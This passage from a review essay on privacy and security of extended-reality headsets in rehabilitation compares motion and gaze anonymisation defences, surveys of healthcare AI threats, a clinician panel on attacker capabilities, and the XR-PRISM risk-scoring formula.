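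*Going Incognito in the Metaverse* adds noise to measurements such as height and arm span, bounded so that a patient does not appear three metres tall. Other proposals remove information. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites two of these. One sends only the rotation of each joint and reportedly made people 75% less identifiable. The other sends velocity instead of position and cut recognition accuracy by 57%. The second looks doubtful now, because Rack and colleagues recommend velocity and acceleration for recognising people, and the benchmark by Frizzo and colleagues supported this for acceleration.

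Nair and colleagues built a stronger model for identifying people from their motion to test the existing defences. It takes 30 seconds of motion (900 frames) and summarises each second using learned statistics, where older systems used fixed ones. A second stage combines the 30 summaries. After training on a large amount of Beat Saber data per player, the model identified more than 90% of 500 people in a different session despite the defences.

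Their alternative, deep motion masking, uses a neural network to replace the user's motion with similar motion that is harder to link to them. They compare it to a voice changer that disguises the speaker but keeps the words. In general terms, training such a network $M$ means balancing two distances:

$$\min_M\; \mathbb{E}\big[d_{\text{action}}(x, M(x)) - \lambda\, d_{\text{person}}(x, M(x))\big].$$

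The first distance is small when the masked motion performs the same action as the original motion $x$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is large when the two motions seem to come from different people. In tests with 1,000 users, Nair and colleagues report at least a twentyfold improvement in anonymity over earlier methods. In a study with 182 participants, the masked motion was nearly three times as hard to distinguish from real motion as the output of earlier methods. These results come from a rhythm game, and a network trained on healthy players might handle the movements of a weak arm poorly.

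### Withholding gaze

Apple's Vision Pro protects gaze data without adding noise. It gives apps the user's selections but not the gaze data behind them, so apps cannot leak that data.

The restriction has to cover every way eye-movement data can leave the headset. The GAZEploit attack bypassed it by reading the eye movements from the user's avatar. An attacker may also use another signal. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that protecting eye data does little to prevent users from being recognized if their head movements remain available.

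Withholding gaze data from apps would disable the sickness detector in *PrivateXR*, which relied mainly on eye data. It would also disable any therapy app that measures what a patient avoids looking at. The operating system could instead run an approved model on the gaze data and give the app only the result, such as a rating of "medium". The therapist could then use only the results that the headset maker chose to support.

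Adding noise to gaze data leaves it usable for more purposes but may make it less useful for each. Kundu and colleagues cite a system that added noise at an epsilon of 10, after which a model identified which of four viewing tasks a person was doing with 76% accuracy. Their own unprotected model reached 98% on the same dataset, but the two used different methods, so the noise may not explain the whole difference.

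### Attackers who know about the defence

Suppose a headset adds 10 centimetres to a patient's recorded height in every session. A recogniser trained on his old recordings, which show him as 1.70 metres tall, mistakes him for somebody else when he appears as 1.80 metres. But if the attacker retrains the recogniser on protected recordings, it can match the 1.80-metre height to this patient, and the defence no longer hides his identity.

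Fresh noise in every frame has a different weakness. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and is independent from frame to frame, an attacker can average 300 frames, or ten seconds at 30 frames a second, and reduce the error to

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 0.6 \text{ centimetres}.$$

Differential privacy accounts for this by adding a privacy loss for every frame, so the total epsilon grows throughout the session. Choosing one new offset for each session avoids both problems, but an attacker can then identify the patient by the rhythm of their movements instead of their height.

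A researcher can test for this by running the attack twice. In the first test, the recogniser trains on ordinary recordings and is tested on protected ones. In the second, it trains and is tested on protected recordings. According to Ibragimov and colleagues, attackers who adapt to the defence consistently do better, and the study of deep motion masking is among those that found this. Yet 26 of the 50 defence papers test only an attacker who is unaware of the defence, 11 test only one who adapts, and 5 test both. A clinic should give little weight to results from tests that use only an unaware attacker, because a vendor's defence will not stay secret for long.

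Most of these papers also test for only one risk. Forty-two test whether a person can be recognised, six whether health information can be inferred, and only one whether mental state can be inferred. A defence that hides a patient's identity well could still reveal a tremor.

### When the noise hides the symptom

A tremor may be both a symptom and a way to identify someone. Ibragimov and colleagues list a login system, HT-Auth, that identifies headset users by subtle head tremors. Removing the tremor from the headset data could help hide a patient's identity, but the patient's therapist may need to measure it.

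Suppose a patient's hand shakes with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, and the headset adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The therapist's software measures a spread of

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12 \text{ centimetres}.$$

If treatment halves the tremor, the measured spread falls only to 1.03 centimetres. The 50% improvement looks like 8%, and the therapist might stop a treatment that works.

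Software given the noise level could subtract it and recover the true size of the tremor over a long recording. But an attacker with the same recording could make the same correction. Anyone else who receives the protected data can measure the same symptoms from it as the therapist.

In the earlier example, even an epsilon of 5 would add noise averaging 8 centimetres to one patient's reach, which could hide a month's progress. Learned masking might be worse in one respect, because its errors would not look like noise. A network trained on healthy movement could complete a reach that the patient failed to finish, and the therapist would see a convincing but false recovery.

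The conflict is much less serious if different people receive different data. The headset could send the patient's original motion to the therapist over an encrypted link and a masked version to the other members of a group class, who only need to see roughly what he is doing. A scoring model could run on the headset and send the clinic's server a score instead of the motion. The software company would then hold less data but find it harder to investigate a wrong score. The therapist would still need the original motion, so somebody would have to secure that copy.

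Usability is another gap in the evidence. Only 10 of the 30 defences that act before or during a session were tested in a user study. Lake and colleagues argue that health services need to check that protections are effective and suitable for care before relying on them. A useful trial of masking would have therapists score the same patients from original and masked motion, then compare the two sets of scores.

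### Protection from the headset maker

Software that adds noise or masks motion must first get the original data from the headset, so it cannot hide that data from the headset's maker, which may also control whether the protection is on. Secure aggregation does not help, because it hides clinics' model updates and not the recordings on the device.

In the remaining three papers, protection acts before the sensors collect data. Ibragimov and colleagues describe methods such as wearing shoes that alter the gait, obscuring the eye-tracking sensors and deliberately moving differently. These methods are tiring or uncomfortable and can make tracking less accurate. In rehabilitation they may defeat the purpose of the treatment, since a patient learning to walk normally can't disguise his walk at the same time.

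Covering a sensor is more practical when the treatment doesn't need that sensor. A clinic could block the eye cameras for an arm exercise, or choose a headset that has none. To protect the movement data that the treatment needs, the clinic could use a headset that works offline and keep it off the internet, but it would lose remote supervision and automatic security updates. Otherwise the patient depends on the headset maker's promises and the law. Ibragimov and colleagues note that a headset maker can at least be identified and has a reputation to lose, whereas a stranger who records an avatar may never be traced.

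## What the published surveys cover and how they rank the risks

Seven surveys cover medical machine-learning models, extended-reality (XR) headsets or both. Several rank the threats, which can help a clinic with a limited budget decide which to deal with first. *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses* (Qayyum, Butt and colleagues, 2022) covers both and treats health care as one of many uses of the metaverse.

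| Survey | Scope | Years searched | Papers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qayyum and colleagues, 2020 | Machine learning in health care | No set range | No fixed set | Narrative |
| Qayyum and colleagues, 2022 | AI in metaverses | No set range | No fixed set | Narrative, with a case study |
| Letafati and Otoum, 2023 | Metaverse health care | No set range | 16 references | Narrative, with one experiment |
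| Lake and colleagues, 2024 | XR security, applied to health care | 2017 to January 2024 | 29 | Google Scholar search |
| Chang and colleagues, 2024, since enlarged | Security of healthcare AI | About ten years | 109 | Search of chosen journals and conferences, a staff survey and experiments |
| Anjum and Mahmud, 2026 | XR security, applied to health care | 2017 to 2024 | 65 | Search of four databases |
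| Ibragimov and colleagues, 2026 | Privacy of XR motion data | No start date, up to mid-2026 | 134 | Database search, one conference by hand, and citations |

In a narrative survey, the writers choose which work to discuss, so readers cannot tell what they left out. The other four surveys describe their searches and their rules for including a paper. A survey's publication date can make its coverage seem more recent than it is. Anjum and Mahmud's survey is from September 2026, but an earlier version appeared at a 2025 conference and the search stops at 2024. It therefore misses the 2025 experiment in which Kundu and colleagues made headset users feel sick by altering a model's input.

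### What each survey added

The 2020 survey by Qayyum and colleagues lists what can go wrong at each stage of a medical model, from data collection to use, including unintended problems. For example, trainees may label scans badly because specialists have no time to do it, or a model trained at one imaging centre may fail on images from another. These problems can cause the same wrong outputs as an attack, but a clinic looking only for attackers would miss them.

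Chang and colleagues went through more than 4,200 medical articles to find out where AI is in use, then sorted the security research by those uses. They found few security studies for some uses, such as predicting how a patient will respond to treatment, although an adaptive rehabilitation program depends on a similar judgement.

The 2022 survey by Qayyum and colleagues brought machine-learning attacks into the metaverse literature. They compared it with seven earlier surveys and found that none covered the security, privacy or trustworthiness of the learned models themselves. They also expected far more people to use virtual worlds than do now, repeating a prediction by Louis Rosenberg, an early developer of augmented reality, that within ten years most people would spend more than two hours a day in VR. Several large platforms have since closed, so a clinic can probably skip the survey's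 parts on stolen avatars and virtual property.

Letafati and Otoum contributed ideas from wireless engineering, including semantic communication, in which a device sends only the information the receiver needs. A camera could send a virtual clinic only the data needed to judge a patient's fitness and leave out his eye movements, so an eavesdropper would have no gaze data to steal. They admit the technique is still in its infancy, and their one experiment, on breast-cancer records, tested differential privacy instead.

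Lake and colleagues translated technical attacks into risks that hospital managers already track, such as legal compliance, finances and staff safety. If an attack disables the headsets, for instance, the hospital has to move patients to another treatment that may work less well. Anjum and Mahmud added a formula for scoring risks. Ibragimov and colleagues covered only motion data and found that the field has grown quickly. Of the 134 papers they reviewed, 34 were available by August 2022 and the other 100 came out over the next four years.

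### What the counts measure

Lake and colleagues conclude that information disclosure is the greatest threat to XR systems, followed by tampering. They base this on a catalogue of 20 attacks, of which 10 involve disclosure and 9 involve tampering. Classifying one attack differently could have reversed the order.

None of the 20 attacks involved repudiation, which means doing something that nobody can later trace to you. Repudiation could still be harmful or common in clinics. For example, a technician who changed a patient's exercise score under a shared login would be hard to trace, but researchers would have little to publish about this because it needs no new technique.

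The other surveys found similarly uneven coverage. Of the 109 works that Chang and colleagues collected, about 39% concern altered inputs and about 36% concern diagnostic images. Only about 7% concern attacks that make a model unavailable, and 2% concern models that predict a person's risk of disease. Coverage is even more uneven in the 62 attack papers that Ibragimov and colleagues found, of which 49 concern recognition and 8 concern health or vital signs.

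These figures show how much researchers have studied each risk, not how dangerous it is. Chang and colleagues point out that privacy law keeps most medical data out of reach, so security researchers use what is public. Public collections of scans are easy to find, which probably helps explain why so many studies cover diagnostic images. Data for studies on recognizing people is also easier to find, since names are easier to get than diagnoses. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that researchers also study recognition because it can help an attacker take over accounts. An attacker with a leaked password could use motion data to find the victim's other accounts and try the same password there.

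The 7% for availability shows that the attention a risk receives can differ greatly from the harm it causes. Chang and colleagues mention malware that kept hospitals in Illinois from submitting insurance claims, which complicated their finances. The criminals did not need to attack an AI model, so a count of AI attacks would not have included the incident, despite the harm to the hospitals.

How common defences appear to be also depends on what each survey counts. Anjum and Mahmud warn that countermeasures are scarce, at about 20% of the papers they reviewed. Ibragimov and colleagues found that 37% of the papers in their survey propose or test a defence. Lake and colleagues put the figure at 62%, but they counted any study that discussed one.

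The searches probably also missed many relevant papers. Lake and colleagues required their search terms to appear in a paper's title, and only one person screened the titles and abstracts. Ibragimov and colleagues searched several databases and then followed the citations to and from the papers they found. They found 45 of their 134 papers, about a third, through these citations. A survey that stopped after the database search might therefore miss many papers.

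The surveys are also not independent. Lake and colleagues' review includes three healthcare papers, one of which is Letafati and Otoum's overview. Anjum and Mahmud cite Lake and colleagues and give the same reason for starting in 2017, that the main consumer headsets went on sale in 2016. Two surveys that report the same gap may be based on many of the same papers.

### What health workers think attackers can do

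Chang and colleagues also asked 106 US health workers how feasible various attacks seemed. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About a quarter were nurses, 15% pharmacists, 15% managers, 13% therapists and 12% doctors. These are average ratings for four of the seven kinds of attacker, with higher numbers meaning more feasible:

| Ability | Patient | Health practitioner | Cloud AI provider | Cybercriminal |
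|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, add or alter training data | 2.19 | 4.78 | 4.92 | 5.14 |
| Reach the model's internals | 1.96 | 3.25 | 4.69 | 4.94 |
| Alter the data a model receives | 2.40 | 4.58 | 4.53 | 5.18 |
| Obtain the model's recommendations | 4.93 | 5.65 | 4.75 | 5.32 |

The health workers thought criminals were the most able to tamper and patients the least. Cloud providers came second for training data and for access to the model. Practitioners ranked slightly above cloud providers for altering a model's input, but a difference of 0.05 among 106 people is too small to be meaningful.

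The last row is less reassuring about patients, because respondents thought patients could obtain a model's recommendations about as easily as a cloud provider could. Many black-box attacks need little more than that. The first question is a poor measure of tampering because it combined reading training data with changing it. A cloud provider that stores the data can read it, which may have raised its rating.

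An online panel like this one can show whether the threats researchers worry about seem realistic to people who work in health care, and here they mostly did. Respondents found it plausible that a cloud company would look at patient data improperly, or that an insurer would manipulate a model's predictions. The large gap between patients and everyone else on tampering would probably appear in another sample too.

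The panel's ratings do not show what attackers can do. Only one respondent was a healthcare IT administrator, so most were judging systems they use but do not run. Nurses and pharmacists may rate criminals highly because they have read about ransomware. People who sign up for paid online studies may differ from other health workers, and the sample covers one country. The questions also did not cover headsets, which give patients at home more control over a model's input.

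The survey is more useful on where staff encounter AI. About 64% of respondents said it was used in features of electronic health records and 47% in administrative work, while relatively few mentioned medical imaging. Security research has almost the reverse emphasis, with most of it on diagnostic images. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since a pharmacist has little reason to know what software the radiology department uses. Even so, the result suggests that most staff don't work with the models security researchers study most. Respondents' most common worry was inaccuracy caused by poor data, not an attack.

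### A formula for ranking risks

Anjum and Mahmud propose a more direct way to rank threats, called XR-PRISM. Experts rate each threat from 1 to 10 on six factors, and the formula combines the ratings into one score:

$$R = 0.15L + 0.15V + 0.10A + 0.30S + 0.20P + 0.10(10 - C).$$

$L$ is the likelihood of an attack, $V$ is the known flaws in the system, and $A$ is the attack surface, the number of exposed sensors, connections and software interfaces. $S$ is the possible harm to the patient's safety, and $P$ is the possible harm to privacy. $C$ is the strength of the existing controls, which the formula subtracts from 10 because better controls reduce the risk. A score up to 3 is low, up to 6 moderate, up to 8 high, and above 8 critical. A moderate score requires preventive controls, a high score requires immediate action, and a critical score requires an emergency response that might include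 shutting the system down.

Their example is an attack that replays recorded motion in a VR therapy system, with ratings of 6, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 4. They print a score of 6.5, but the formula gives

$$0.90 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 2.40 + 1.80 + 0.60 = 7.15.$$

Leaving out the last term gives 6.55, which may explain the mistake. Both scores fall in the high band, so the advice would be the same.

The formula is more revealing when it compares two different threats. Suppose a clinic wants to compare the risk that someone recognises a patient from movement with the risk that someone puts a false overlay in a surgeon's headset. These ratings are illustrative and do not come from an expert panel:

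| Factor | Weight | Recognition | False overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, $L$ | 0.15 | 8 | 3 |
| Known flaws, $V$ | 0.15 | 6 | 6 |
| Attack surface, $A$ | 0.10 | 7 | 5 |
| Harm to safety, $S$ | 0.30 | 1 | 9 |
| Harm to privacy, $P$ | 0.20 | 9 | 2 |
| Strength of controls, $C$ | 0.10, applied to $10-C$ | 3 | 3 |
| **Score** | | **5.60** | **5.65** |
| **Score with the safety and privacy weights swapped** | | **6.40** | **4.95** |

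With the published weights, the false overlay scores very slightly higher than recognition, and both threats are moderate. Changing only the weights, to 0.30 for privacy and 0.20 for safety, puts recognition well ahead and moves it into the high band, which calls for immediate action.

A clinic can work out where the order flips. Let $w$ be the weight on safety and $0.5 - w$ the weight on privacy, so that the two still add up to 0.5. With the ratings above, the scores are

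$$R_{\text{recognition}} = 8 - 8w, \qquad R_{\text{overlay}} = 3.55 + 7w,$$

and they are equal when $w \approx 0.297$. The published weight of 0.30 is just above that point. The ratings matter as much as the weights, since lowering the overlay's likelihood from 3 to 2 would also put recognition first.

Anjum and Mahmud acknowledge this weakness. They call the weights "initial heuristics" and plan to refine them with a Delphi panel, in which experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. A panel could settle on better weights for a typical hospital, but the weights would still involve a value judgement, because a psychiatric clinic and a surgical department may reasonably disagree about how much privacy matters compared with physical safety.

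The formula can overstate unlikely risks because it adds the factors together. Risk assessments often multiply likelihood by harm instead, which gives a low score to a disaster that almost never happens. In this formula, likelihood contributes at most 1.5 points. An attack with a likelihood of 1 but the maximum harm to both safety and privacy would score 7.25 if its other ratings matched the overlay's, and would be classed as needing immediate action although hardly anyone would attempt it. The formula can also understate a serious danger. If the false overlay could kill the patient, raising its safety rating to 10 would bring its total to only 5.95, which is still moderate, because the attack reveals so little private information.

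A clinic could still use the six factors as a checklist. Comparing safety and privacy risks separately would be better than relying on the total score, and a ranking should be considered firm only if reasonable changes to the weights don't alter it.

### Why nobody has tested the risks in a clinic

Better evidence would make the ratings less of a guess. None of the 29 studies that Lake and colleagues reviewed tested anything in a clinic, and only 3 mention health care. They tested only the user's equipment, nearly always headsets, and left out the servers and hospital systems that a headset connects to.

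Anjum and Mahmud found the same gap a year or so later. Researchers who try XR treatments on patients seldom examine security, while those who study XR security mostly use generic test systems. Because of this gap, "healthcare" in their paper's title covers attacks that could apply to health care, whether or not anyone had tried them there.

There are some good reasons for the limited testing. Chang and colleagues cite the ethical barriers to attacking a working medical system, and no hospital should let a researcher move a stroke patient's safety boundary when the patient could fall. But many useful tests would put nobody at risk. Staff could wear the headsets in place of patients. Researchers could run a recognition attack on a hospital's existing recordings, with the patients' consent, or ask therapists to pick out altered sessions from genuine ones. Lake and colleagues recommend studying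 each health service separately, because a defence that suits phobia treatment may interfere with hand therapy.

Published defences are also difficult for hospitals to check, because only 18 of the 50 defence papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed made any code or data public. Motion recordings can identify people, which is a reason to withhold the data but usually not the code. The tests involved between 4 and 56,082 people, with a median of 61, so even papers on similar defences may be hard to compare.

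Chang and colleagues suggest changing the rules for reporting medical AI research. Two widely used checklists, TRIPOD for studies of prediction models and CONSORT-AI for trials of AI treatments, do not require an analysis of the model's security. If they did, researchers testing a new VR therapy would have to report at least who could alter its data and what happened when they tried to alter the data themselves.
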